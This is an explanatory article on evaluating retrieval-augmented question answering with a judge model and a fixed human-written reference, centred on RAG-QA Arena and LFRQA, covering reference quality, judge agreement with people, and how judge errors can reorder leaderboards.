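# Ranking retrieval-augmented question answering systems with a judge model and a fixed reference

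## Retrieval-augmented answers and why a model is asked to judge them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages that a search component has fetched for it. Developers use RAG in fields such as healthcare, finance and technology, where a model's training may leave gaps, and they need a way to tell which of many such systems answers best. Some leaderboards use a second language model, the judge model, to compare each system's answers with a fixed reference, which is one set of answers used for every system. The leaderboard then counts wins and ties. The clearest example is RAG-QA Arena, a 2024 benchmark from Amazon's cloud division, which uses a collection of human-written answers called LFRQA (Long-form RobustQA) as its fixed reference.

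### From question to answer

In *RAG-QA Arena*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024) split every document in a collection into passages of at most 100 words before any questions come in. Their finance collection of 57,638 documents becomes 105,777 passages. For each question, a search component called the retriever picks the passages that look most relevant, five in the main experiments. The language model then receives the question and those passages and writes an answer in its own words.

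One of their questions is "why should a company go public?" Three documents in the collection are relevant. One explains that a listing raises money for the business and makes the shares easy to trade, another that employees with stock options benefit, and the third says that the point is to get money. A system that found these passages might reply, "A company goes public to raise money, and a listing lets its owners sell their shares." That is a decent answer, but it is difficult to get a computer to recognise it as one.

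### Why counting shared words fails

Much of the earlier research on question answering dealt with answers of a few words, for which two simple scores worked well. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) gives the usual definitions. Exact match is 1 if the system's answer is identical to an acceptable reference answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit. It is 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the system's words that occur in the reference and recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that occur in the system's answer.

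RobustQA, the older dataset that LFRQA builds on, contains short phrases that annotators copied from the documents. One phrase for the question about going public is "get money". Without its articles, the reply above has fourteen words, and only "money" matches that phrase. Its precision is 1/14, its recall is 1/2, its F1 is 0.125, and its exact match is 0. The wrong reply "lose money" would get an F1 of 0.5. Every helpful word beyond the short phrase lowers a system's precision, which is why Han and colleagues call such scores unfair to modern language models.

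Word overlap with a reference answer remains a poor measure of quality even when the reference is a paragraph long. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) examined ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed. The questions came from ELI5, a dataset of explanations that Reddit users wrote for laypeople. Copying the question five times, with no answer, scored 20.0, while the original RAG system of 2020 scored 16.1. The paper's own system scored 24.4 and the longest human answer 21.2, yet volunteers who compared those two preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%. Longer text raises ROUGE-L whatever it contains, and an open question has many good answers with little wording in common.

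The case against word overlap is weaker than it may sound when answers are short. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) measured how much RAG systems lose when a question arrives over several turns of conversation, using both token F1 and a judge model. The two measurements correlated at 0.94 or higher across configurations. Word overlap can misjudge a single answer and still compare systems correctly on average, as long as its errors affect all systems equally. That is harder to rely on with paragraphs, since systems differ in how much they write. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026), which tests a system for staff at a scientific facility, calls verbatim matching of whole responses uninformative. Its overlap scores use short phrases that a language model distilled from the long reference answers.

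### Three uses of a judge model

People can judge the answers, but this is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using a language model instead, and the three uses it distinguished are still standard. A judge model can grade a single answer on a scale. It can compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one or declare a tie. It can also check an answer against a reference answer supplied in the prompt.

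Grades for single answers may miss small differences between systems, and they tend to shift when the judge model changes. Comparisons of two answers are steadier, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. An answer key usually has to come from people, but it can help a great deal. On ten maths questions, each with two rival answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution in the prompt, it did so in 3 of 20. The sample is tiny, but GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, so the wrong answers in the prompt had misled it.

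More encouragingly, the same study found that GPT-4's preferences on open-ended chat questions matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Judge models spread quickly after that, and RAG research now uses them routinely. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), for example, GPT-5 receives the question, the reference answers and the system's answer, and returns a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A judge can also compare two answers while having the correct one for reference, as in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*.

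The same text can serve as an answer key or as a fixed reference. An answer key defines what counts as correct, so a system can do no better than agree with it. When the text is a fixed reference, the judge compares the system's answer with it and may rate the system's answer higher.

### Arenas with human voters

The idea of ranking by contests comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types any prompt and two anonymous models reply side by side. The visitor votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask for a choice instead of a mark because thousands of strangers will never apply one grading scale in the same way, but each of them can say which of two answers they prefer. The site had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard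 Illusion* (2025) puts the total at over 3 million. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into one strength score per competitor.

Similar arenas followed for specialized fields, including Copilot Arena for programming and SciArena for questions about the scientific literature (both described in *DSArena*, 2026). The closest to RAG is Search Arena, which compares models that search the web before they reply. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gathered 12,652 votes in seven weeks. Answers with more citations did better, and citations unrelated to the claim beside them correlated with winning almost as strongly as citations that supported it (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). The analysis is only correlational, but it suggests that many voters notice that a source is cited but do not open it.

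Human arenas are too slow to be practical for someone developing a system. Chatbot Arena gathered about 8,000 votes per model on average, and a team that wants to know by tomorrow whether a change to its retriever helped cannot wait for that many.

### One opponent for everybody

The cheaper design still compares two answers at a time, and is often called an "arena", but a judge model, rather than human voters, picks the better one. The judge compares every system's answers with the same reference answers on the same list of questions. Two general-purpose benchmarks established this design, both using another model's answers as the fixed reference.

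AlpacaEval uses 805 instructions typical of what people ask a chatbot. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reference answers and the judge was based on the same model. For each instruction, the judge outputs a probability that the system's answer is better than the reference, and the system's win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage. A model compared with itself therefore scores 50%, and swapping system and reference turns a win rate of 30% into 70%. The paper presents AlpacaEval as a low-cost approximation to Chatbot Arena.

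The team behind Chatbot Arena built Arena-Hard-Auto to test systems on harder questions. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts from the site's visitors. They had a language model score each prompt for qualities such as specificity and complexity, then drew 500 from the highest-scoring topic clusters. The judge compares each system's answers with those of a fixed reference, an early version of GPT-4. It first writes its own solution, then rates the two answers on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. It judges each prompt twice, with the order of the answers swapped, which makes 1,000 judgments per system and costs about $20.

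Ranking K systems takes K(K−1)/2 matches in a full tournament, but only K matches against a single reference. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, ran both designs with 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version. Judging all pairs took 173,250 comparisons per judge, while using one reference took 16,500. The gap widens as a leaderboard grows, because each new system needs one match instead of a match with every system already listed. RAG-QA Arena has far more questions, about 16,000, and judging one system on all of them cost about $300. At that rate, judging the eleven models in its first ranking cost $3,300, and judging all 55 pairings among them would have cost $16,500.

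The design does not directly compare the systems being ranked. If system A beats the reference more often than system B does, the leaderboard places A above B. That inference is safe only if the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to the reference and the reference to B, it also prefers A to B.

Han and colleagues adopted this design but replaced the reference model's answers with LFRQA's. They also considered showing the judge two systems' answers with the LFRQA answer as a key, but decided against it because the number of pairs would again grow with the square of K. That is a sound reason not to compare systems in pairs, but it does not rule out grading each answer alone against the key, which takes as few judgments as using the fixed reference. The reason to prefer comparison with the LFRQA answer over such grading would have to be that side-by-side comparison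 picks up finer differences. The judge also does not see the retrieved passages, because they are long and wrong ones could mislead it. As a result, it cannot tell whether a system's answer follows from what the system retrieved or from something the model remembered.

### Reliability and validity

Trust in such a ranking depends on its reliability and validity, two properties that *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) borrows from the social sciences. Reliability concerns random error, which could change the order of the systems if someone reran the leaderboard with fresh verdicts from the judge or a new sample of questions. Validity concerns systematic error, which could make a higher place reflect something other than better answers, such as length.

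A ranking can be reliable and still worthless if the judge does not respond to differences that matter. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judge models on edited scientific claims. With the judges set to be about equally steady, their verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of the edits that preserved a claim's meaning. When an edit made a claim overreach its evidence, the verdict should have changed, but it did so only 31.9% of the time. Grading overclaiming is a narrower task than comparing answers to everyday questions, so these figures do not transfer directly, but they show that steadiness alone is little evidence of a good judge.

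The usual evidence for validity is agreement with people. Dubois and colleagues report that AlpacaEval's ranking correlated at 0.94 with Chatbot Arena's even before they corrected it for length. Chehbouni and colleagues object that human judgments may also be poor measurements, and the voters in Search Arena who rewarded irrelevant citations show that this concern applies to retrieval-augmented systems.

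Either kind of error can enter a leaderboard like RAG-QA Arena through the reference, the judge, the scoring rule or the test settings. The reference is the set of answers against which every system is compared. The judge is a particular model with a particular prompt. The scoring rule converts wins, ties and losses into a score that determines the ranking. The test settings determine which documents the systems search, how many passages they receive, and what they should do when the passages hold no answer.

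## The human-written reference answers

A system in RAG-QA Arena wins or loses only against the LFRQA answers, so its score depends on how good they are. Amazon researchers produced these answers in two rounds. For *RobustQA*, Han, Qi and colleagues (2023) first paid annotators to mark short answers in documents. A year later, an overlapping team paid annotators to merge the short answers into paragraphs.

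### Marking short answers

The questions and documents come from two older datasets, FiQA for finance and LoTTE for lifestyle, recreation, technology, science and writing. Both list the relevant documents for each question but do not mark where in a document the answer is. These labels are enough to test a search engine, but not a system that writes answers.

For RobustQA, annotators read the relevant documents and copied up to three spans word for word from each, with each span at most about 16 words long. They discarded a document if it turned out to be irrelevant or contained no precise answer. The number of spans grows with the number of documents, and the average ranges from 3.0 per question in finance to 6.2 in writing.

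Only one annotator marked the answer spans for each RobustQA question, because paying for several was too expensive. RobustQA therefore has no figure for how often two annotators would mark the same spans. This matters for LFRQA because the spans determine what each of its answers has to include.

### Merging them into one answer

In the second round, annotators saw the question, all its relevant documents and the highlighted spans on one page. They had to combine every span into a single coherent answer, and omitting any span counted as a failure. They could add other information from the documents if it helped. They also cited the supporting documents after each sentence, but only for quality control, and the team removed the citations before comparing answers.

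For the question "why should a company go public?", the annotator wrote a two-sentence answer from the three documents. One sentence cites two of the documents and gives raising money as the reason, along with easy trading and the chance to issue new shares. The other cites the remaining document and adds the benefit to employees.

The answer follows the instructions but is not especially good. It is 38 words long, and its grammar is clumsy. The reason it gives for the company raising money, "because the shares can be easily bought and sold", is really an advantage of being listed. It also leaves out what the money is for, which one document explains (investing in the business or paying off existing shareholders). A competent language model with the same three documents could probably do better.

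Merging is harder when the documents disagree. For more than 200 questions, RobustQA has one span that begins with "yes" and another that begins with "no". One such question is whether readers of an English text will understand the word "schadenfreude". The LFRQA answer says the word has become more common but most English-speaking adults would not recognise it. This is far easier to read than a list of contradictory fragments. However, the answer also reports "a consensus" that people don't generally understand the word, which is odd because the sources disagreed.

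About 65% of LFRQA's answers draw on two or more documents, and 4.9% draw on at least ten. A system that finds only one good passage will often miss part of the reference answer.

### The audit

A team of linguists checked a random 10% of each batch of answers. If fewer than 90% of the sampled answers were valid, they sent the whole batch back to the annotators, repeating this until it passed. An answer failed if it omitted a span or other clearly relevant information, included irrelevant information, read badly, or had wrong or missing citations. RobustQA had used the same 10% sample and 90% pass mark.

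This is a reasonable procedure for a dataset of this size, but a batch can pass with a tenth of its answers faulty, or somewhat more if the sample happened to underrepresent them. The linguists checked only whether an answer matched its documents, so an answer that faithfully merged three mistaken posts would pass.

The biomedical answers come from BioASQ rather than from this process. Biomedical experts wrote BioASQ's questions from research papers in the PubMed database. BioASQ provides a short "exact" answer and a longer "ideal" answer for each question. RobustQA used the exact answers, and LFRQA used the ideal ones without further annotation. The ideal answers are much shorter than the merged answers, because most of the questions ask for a fact and need little explanation.

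The resulting test set has about 16,100 questions in seven domains. About 10,000 more, from the five LoTTE domains, are for developing systems.

### What people preferred

Han and colleagues tested the reference on 700 questions, 100 from each domain. Three people compared each pair of answers and the majority decided, with a tie if there was no majority. They preferred LFRQA's answers to RobustQA's spans, listed one per line, by 83.9% to 6.1%. The two contain much the same information, so this mostly shows that people prefer a paragraph to a list of fragments. The instructions also encouraged that preference, with a worked example in which a merged answer is rated better than a bare list of contradictory spans.

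The comparisons with language models are more informative. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 answered the same questions from five retrieved passages. People preferred LFRQA's answer in 59.1% of comparisons and GPT-4's in 29.9%, with 11.0% ties. LFRQA also beat two open models, Mixtral 8x22B by 54.4% to 31.7% and Llama 3 70B by 65.0% to 24.0%. RobustQA's spans lost to GPT-4 by 13.7% to 78.1%. They would have made a poor fixed reference, because nearly every modern system would have beaten them on most questions.

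The annotators had every document that the older datasets listed as relevant, with the key phrases already highlighted, while GPT-4 had only what the retriever found. We therefore can't conclude that the annotators were better writers than GPT-4.

A smaller test put GPT-4 and LFRQA on more equal terms. For 100 questions, GPT-4 received the relevant passages and RobustQA's spans, and had to combine all the spans into a cited answer of about 100 words. Linguists then compared its answers with LFRQA's. LFRQA scored 90.8% for completeness against GPT-4's 75.3%, 88.9% for citation accuracy against 65.5%, and 48.1% for helpfulness against 35.2%.

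Han and colleagues conclude that human annotation is "both valuable and necessary" for the task. The evidence is fairly good on completeness and citations, although the human answers came from a process that sent back whole batches for faults in completeness or citations. The evidence is weaker on helpfulness. If the two helpfulness scores are the shares of questions on which the linguists preferred each version, a difference of 13 questions in 100 could well be chance. The gap is also less than half the 29-point gap in the larger test, which would make sense if much of LFRQA's advantage there came from better information, though the comparison is rough because the two tests used different raters. The conclusion applies to a model from early 2024, not to what a current model could do with the same documents.

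A similar preference appeared in a second benchmark, whose references were written differently. For *MTRAG*, Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) had annotators at IBM hold conversations with a working RAG system. At each turn, the annotator asked a question, corrected the set of retrieved passages and then repaired the system's draft answer. Annotators changed the draft in 92% of turns. The final references were therefore written jointly by a model and a person, although *MTRAG* describes its conversations as human-generated.

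Raters then compared these references with answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on 152 questions that the documents could answer at least in part. The references had a win rate of 59.3%, against 47.8% for GPT-4o and 47.4% for Llama. (Each of these figures pools comparisons with two opponents, so the closeness to LFRQA's 59.1% is a coincidence.) The raters also scored each answer from 1 to 4 on several qualities:

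| Quality | Reference | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the passages | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Completeness | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Appropriateness to the question | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Naturalness | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

The models' answers were as natural as the repaired references and kept to the question as well, but they were less faithful and less complete. These raters could check faithfulness and completeness because they had the relevant passages, while the raters in the LFRQA tests saw only the question and the two answers.

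### What it takes to beat the reference

In RAG-QA Arena, people and the judge model follow nearly the same instructions. The answer with less false information wins, and if neither has any, the one with more true or helpful information wins. So a system can beat the reference by avoiding a mistake the reference makes or by including useful information the reference lacks.

A system struggles to add anything when its retriever has missed most of what the annotator read. RAG-QA Arena's first ranking used the retriever ColBERTv2, which Han and colleagues had already tested on RobustQA. At least one of its top five passages contained a marked answer for 75% of the questions in writing and 69% in lifestyle, but only about 51% in finance and technology. Even then, the passages may contain only one of five or six marked spans. A system can therefore use its passages perfectly and still lose to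 an annotator who had all the documents.

This handicap is the same for every system that receives the same passages, so it need not distort their ranking. The best system in the original paper reached a win rate of 41.3%, which Han and colleagues take as evidence that LFRQA's quality is hard to surpass. But the human writers and the systems had different information, so the win rate doesn't show which of them writes better.

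Later systems with better search scored much higher. Contextual AI, a company that sells RAG systems, reports 71.2% on RAG-QA Arena for its own product and 66.8% for a combination of Cohere's search models with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures are hard to compare with the original ones, and Rodriques and Skarlinski (2025), in *PaperQA2 achieves SOTA performance on RAG-QA Arena's science benchmark*, found the company's exact method unclear. Their system, PaperQA2, ranked first in the science domain. It can search again after seeing a candidate answer, and it uses a language model to re-rank and summarise the passages. Newer language models probably account for some of these gains too.

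A system may also beat the reference because the reference is wrong or out of date. Much of the source material is forum posts. Katsis and colleagues, who use the same FiQA posts, describe them as short, informal and often subjective. One of RobustQA's example questions is why people had to blow into Nintendo game cartridges to make them work. The source is a post by someone who used to do it and thinks moisture had something to do with it. Another example, about shrinking video files, comes from a post that opens with a note that it dates from 2009 and then recommends a newer format.

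For questions like these, the reference reports what some people on a forum said. That may be what the person asking wants, particularly on matters of taste or experience. But on a technical question, a system with better information than the forum could give a correct answer that contradicts the reference, and the judge would have to determine which is right.

### Why the judge does not see the passages

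The judge has to make that decision without the documents. Han and colleagues withhold them partly because retrieved passages are long and noisy. They also regard a complete LFRQA answer as a summary of everything relevant in the collection, and think it is a more concise and informative basis for comparison than the passages.

The length argument is weak, at least for the main experiments, because five passages of at most 100 words add up to no more than 500, which any current judge model can handle easily. Noise is a better reason to use a reference. Many retrieved passages are irrelevant, and when systems use different retrievers, the judge would get different evidence for each system instead of the same reference text every time.

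The more complete a reference answer is, the better it can stand in for the documents. Annotators read only the documents that the older datasets had labelled relevant, and RobustQA allowed three spans from each, so a system may find a correct and useful fact that nobody marked. Under the instructions, information counts as untruthful if its truth is hard to determine, so a judge that can't tell whether the fact is true may count it against the system.

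More seriously, the judge cannot check whether an answer is grounded in the retrieved passages. The prompt requires the systems to rely on the passages and not on their own knowledge, but a system that answers correctly from its own knowledge can still win. That may be fine for a member of the public asking about travel, but a company that wants answers based strictly on its own policies would need a different test.

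The reference can partly make up for the missing passages. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which virus the drug cidofovir is indicated for. One retrieved passage gives its marketed use, treating an eye infection caused by cytomegalovirus, and others describe its activity against many more viruses in laboratory and animal studies. Mixtral 8x22B confused the two and wrote that the drug is indicated for a wide variety of DNA viruses. A judge with the passages could trace the mistake. A judge without them has only the LFRQA answer, which names just cytomegalovirus, and its own knowledge of the drug. The LFRQA answer suggests that Mixtral's is too broad, but the judge could also take Mixtral's longer list for a more complete answer.

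The annotation page for LFRQA included a second task, in which annotators had to edit their answer so that it was no longer faithful to the passages but was still helpful. Showing a judge the original and edited answers, with and without the passages, would show how often it needs the passages to notice the difference.

### Reference length and win rates by domain

A short reference should be easier to beat than a long one if a system can win by adding true information. The LFRQA answer on cidofovir, for example, has only 13 words. GPT-4o's answer gives the drug's use against cytomegalovirus and also mentions its activity against other viruses, which is a good reason to prefer it under the instructions.

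The win rates by domain in the paper's main experiment give this idea some support. The table lists them in order of reference length.

| Domain | Test questions | Words per LFRQA answer | GPT-4o win rate | GPT-4 Turbo win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 1,956 | 30.0 | 52.9% | 36.0% |
| Recreation | 2,094 | 60.3 | 40.4% | 36.7% |
| Finance | 3,612 | 69.1 | 38.4% | 40.6% |
| Writing | 2,695 | 88.0 | 28.4% | 26.2% |
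| Science | 1,423 | 92.0 | 42.8% | 42.6% |
| Lifestyle | 2,208 | 99.5 | 25.1% | 23.2% |
| Technology | 2,111 | 99.7 | 35.6% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o won most often in biomedicine, where the references are shortest, and least often in lifestyle, where they are more than three times as long. Across the seven domains, the correlation between reference length and GPT-4o's win rate is −0.79. But GPT-4o has its second-highest win rate in science, where the references are also long, and its win rate is ten points higher in technology than in lifestyle, although the references are as long. Without biomedicine, the correlation weakens to −0.50, which is weak evidence of a relationship with only six domains.

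GPT-4 Turbo's results are another reason to doubt that short references are easy to beat in general. If they were, GPT-4 Turbo should have benefited too, but its win rate in biomedicine is only 36.0%, lower than in finance and science, and the correlation between its win rate and reference length over all seven domains is just −0.30. GPT-4o's prompt differed slightly from the other models', which may have contributed to its unusual result.

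These figures are only suggestive, because the domains also differ in subject, kind of question and how often the retriever succeeds, and the biomedical references come from a different source. A better test would compare long and short references within a single domain, preferably on questions for which the retriever found the same share of the marked spans. It would also have to account for the length of the system's answer, since a general bias toward longer answers in the judge could produce the same pattern.

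## The judge model and its agreement with people

The reference answers affect the ranking only through a judge model's verdicts. RAG-QA Arena's judge is GPT-4-0125-preview, the January 2024 version of GPT-4, which is also one of the eleven systems in the ranking. Han and colleagues tested whether its verdicts match people's by having the model and people compare the same answers on their sample of 700 questions.

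### What the judge receives and returns

The judge sees a question and two answers, one from a system and one from LFRQA. The prompt presents the answers in random order and labels them only as answer 1 and answer 2. The judge writes fewer than 50 words of reasoning, then outputs 1 or 2 for the answer it prefers, or 0 if it is not sure, which counts as a tie.

The judge applies the same priorities as the human annotators, with truthfulness first, so the amount of true or helpful information matters only if both answers are entirely true. Han and colleagues also list completeness as a criterion, but the judge's prompt defines only truthfulness and helpfulness, so completeness is covered by the rule that the answer with more true information wins. The prompt describes an ideal answer as one with only relevant information, but none of its rules ranks a concise answer above a padded one.

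Three worked examples come after the rules. The first two are about the spellings "publicly" and "publically" and about what cooks in the past did with egg whites. In each, both answers are true and the one with more information wins. The third, on whether the text encoding UTF-16 is harmful, is a tie. No example shows an answer losing because it is false, although the most important rule is that false answers lose. Both winning answers are also longer than the losing ones, which might encourage the judge to favour length.

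The human annotators, hired through the crowdsourcing platform Appen, chose from five options ranging from "better" to "worse". Han and colleagues merged these into win, tie and loss. If the three people judging a pair gave three different verdicts, the result was a tie.

This last rule makes tie rates harder to compare. On answers from three systems, the human verdict was a tie on 11.0% to 13.9% of questions, and the judge's was a tie on only 4.0% to 4.9%. Some of the human ties arose because annotators disagreed, not because they found the answers equally good. A single judge model has no other annotators to disagree with, so we'd expect it to produce fewer ties even if it assessed every answer as people do.

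### How closely the verdicts agree

Han and colleagues tried five models as the judge, plus an ensemble that took the majority vote of the best three. They compared each judge's verdicts with people's using Pearson's correlation. This requires numerical verdicts, for example 1 if the system wins, 0 for a tie and −1 if it loses. The correlation is the covariance of the two sets of numbers divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 if the two sets rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

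| Judge | Llama 3 70B's answers | Mixtral 8x22B's answers | GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0125-preview | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

GPT-4-0125-preview agreed best with people, so it became the judge. That was a reasonable choice, but its lead was tiny. With 700 questions, a correlation near 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.05, and both Mixtral and Llama 3 came within 0.05 of the winner on every system. GPT-4o was noticeably worse as a judge, although it ranked first as a system.

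Han and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two raters agree, corrected for chance. The formula is κ = (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the share of questions on which they agree and e is the share expected if each rater gave its usual mix of verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

People preferred GPT-4's answers on 29.9% of questions, preferred LFRQA on 59.1% and tied on 11.0%. The judge's figures were 32.0%, 63.1% and 4.9%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.299 × 0.320 + 0.591 × 0.631 + 0.110 × 0.049, or about 0.47. Given the kappa of 0.44, this means the judge and the human majority gave the same verdict on about 71% of questions. The same calculation gives about 69% for Mixtral (kappa 0.43) and 74% for Llama 3 (0.45). A judge that always chose LFRQA would have agreed with people on 59% of the GPT-4 comparisons,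 with a kappa of 0.

The judge and people disagree on between a quarter and a third of questions, and their different use of ties can't explain all of the disagreement. Even if the judge and people never called a tie on the same question, they would have picked opposite winners on at least 11% to 14% of questions, depending on the system.

Whether this level of agreement is good depends on how often people agree with each other. If two annotators also disagree on 30% of questions, there is little room for a judge to do better. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which tests judges of RAG answers, reports both correlation and kappa and checks whether each judge falls within the range of human agreement. The same check is possible here because Han and colleagues released all three annotators' verdicts on each question.

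### What "highly correlated" can mean

Question by question, the judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.54 with people's, so people's verdicts account for about 29% of the variance in the judge's (0.54 squared). The description of the two as "highly correlated" in the paper's abstract is generous for individual questions.

For a leaderboard, though, the judge needs to rank systems in the order people would. Mistakes on individual questions might cancel out over thousands of questions. The judge ranked the three systems as people did, with Mixtral first, then GPT-4, then Llama 3. But a random order of three systems would match one time in six, and Mixtral's win rate with the human annotators was only 1.8 points above GPT-4's, a gap that could easily be chance with 700 questions. The human data confirm little more than that Llama 3 is behind the other two.

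The full ranking has eleven systems, which form 55 pairs. The top five have win rates between 32.8% and 36.9%, so many of these pairs are close, and we should expect a judge to struggle with close pairs. The judge's correlation with people was 0.82 when it compared LFRQA's paragraphs with RobustQA's lists of phrases, an easy choice, but only 0.52 to 0.54 when it compared LFRQA with the language models' answers. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers generally establish the reliability of judges under conditions unlike those in which developers use them, and that tests should focus on systems of similar capability.

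### How errors reach the ranking

Suppose people would prefer system A to the reference on 40% of questions and system B on 36%. Ignoring ties for now, suppose the judge detects a share c = 80% of these true wins and wrongly records a win on a share f = 20% of the other questions. If a system's true win rate is w, its observed win rate is cw + f(1 − w).

System A then scores 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44.0%, and system B scores 0.8 × 36% + 0.2 × 64% = 41.6%. Both scores are too high, and the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, but A is still ahead. If c and f are the same for both systems, the judge's errors multiply the gap by c − f (here 0.6), so they can't reverse the order unless the judge is worse than guessing.

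If the false-win rate for B rises to 25%, B scores 0.8 × 36% + 0.25 × 64% = 44.8% and takes the lead. The judge's accuracy on B falls only from 80% to 76.8%, a drop that a small validation study could easily miss. Any false-win rate above 23.75% for B would put it ahead, and an even smaller difference in false-win rates could reverse the order of systems less than 4 points apart.

The judge can treat a system differently without recognising it. B might make more of the mistakes that the judge tends to overlook. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark on which 21 judges compared conversations grounded in reference material, found that weaker judges fail sharply on particular types of error. Such a judge would unfairly favour a system prone to one of those errors.

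Ties make it harder to rank systems correctly. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that a judge that behaves the same way toward every system is enough to recover the correct ranking when answers have two possible grades, but not when they have three or more, such as win, tie and loss. Suppose system A truly wins on 40% of questions and ties on 5%, while system B wins on 36% and ties on 12%. For both systems, the judge catches 80% of true wins and awards a false win on 60% of true ties and 10% of true losses. A's observed win rate is 32 + 3 + 5.5 = 40.5%, and B's is 28.8 + 7.2 + 5.2 = 41.2%. B ranks above A because it has more ties that the judge mistakes for wins.

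In RAG-QA Arena, the judge model recorded a win or loss for more than half of the comparisons that people had called ties. This could have changed the order of the systems, depending on how those wins and losses were split for each system.

### Judges as rankers of systems

In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tested judges on many more systems. They had each of 48 judges rank 63 systems by their answers to the 500 questions of Arena-Hard. Forty of the judges paired one of ten language models with one of four kinds of prompt, and the other eight were reward models, which output a quality score directly. The researchers then compared each judge's ranking with the one from human votes in Chatbot Arena.

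They measured agreement using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The best judge reached 0.83, so it reversed between 8% and 9% of pairs. Judges that did better on individual answers weren't always better at ranking systems. This fits the arithmetic above, since a judge can be accurate on most answers and still favour one system.

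Most judges in their study produced better rankings when they graded each answer alone than when they compared it with a fixed reference, which was a set of answers from an early GPT-4. This raises a doubt about leaderboards that use a fixed reference, although GPT-4o was an exception and reached 0.82 with the comparison. It's hard to know whether the result applies to RAG-QA Arena, because LFRQA gives the judge information from the documents that it may not have otherwise, while GPT-4's answers to general questions give it much less.

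More recent models have not settled the matter. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five judges from three companies reassessed 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems. (This is a different Han from the one behind RAG-QA Arena.)

| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Kendall's tau with human ranking | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
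| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

A judge can thus disagree with people on many individual answers and still rank systems almost as they do. Higher kappas were also associated with better rankings, which is mildly encouraging for RAG-QA Arena's judge, whose kappas were 0.43 to 0.45. But the figures aren't directly comparable, because each Chatbot Arena vote came from one person instead of a majority of three, and the sample left out human ties although the judges could still declare ties. Both differences would lower the Chatbot Arena kappas.

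The larger Claude models agreed less with voters than the small one did, so a more capable model isn't automatically a better stand-in for people. Han and Kim point out that lower agreement doesn't make the larger models' verdicts less correct, because voters may have preferred worse answers.

Asking more questions doesn't correct a judge's consistent preferences either. Han and Kim took 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference and measured how many verdicts a judge needed to reliably pick the same winner as people. Haiku needed only 25 verdicts for 22 of the pairs. Luna didn't reliably pick the same winner for 16 of the pairs, even with the largest samples tested, which had up to 100 verdicts. RAG-QA Arena's 16,000 questions make its win rates precise, but they would not remove a consistent error in favour of one system.

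### Judging answers based on documents

Most Chatbot Arena questions don't come with documents. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark for judges with 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries and their source documents. The texts in each pair differ in one main respect. A judge must pick the better one in both orders to be marked correct, so random guessing scores 25%. OpenAI's o1 did best overall with 55.3%, while GPT-4o scored 45.8%.

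Several of the question answering tests use LFRQA. For the completeness test, a language model removed some points from an LFRQA answer and expanded others, which kept the length similar. For the conciseness test, it padded the answer with quotations from the documents. The table gives the results for question answering.

| What makes one answer better | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| It answers, while the other needlessly refuses | 64.0% | 96.0% |
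| It rightly refuses, while the other invents an answer | 52.0% | 48.4% |
| It is more faithful to the documents | 68.0% | 84.4% |
| It is more complete | 39.6% | 48.4% |
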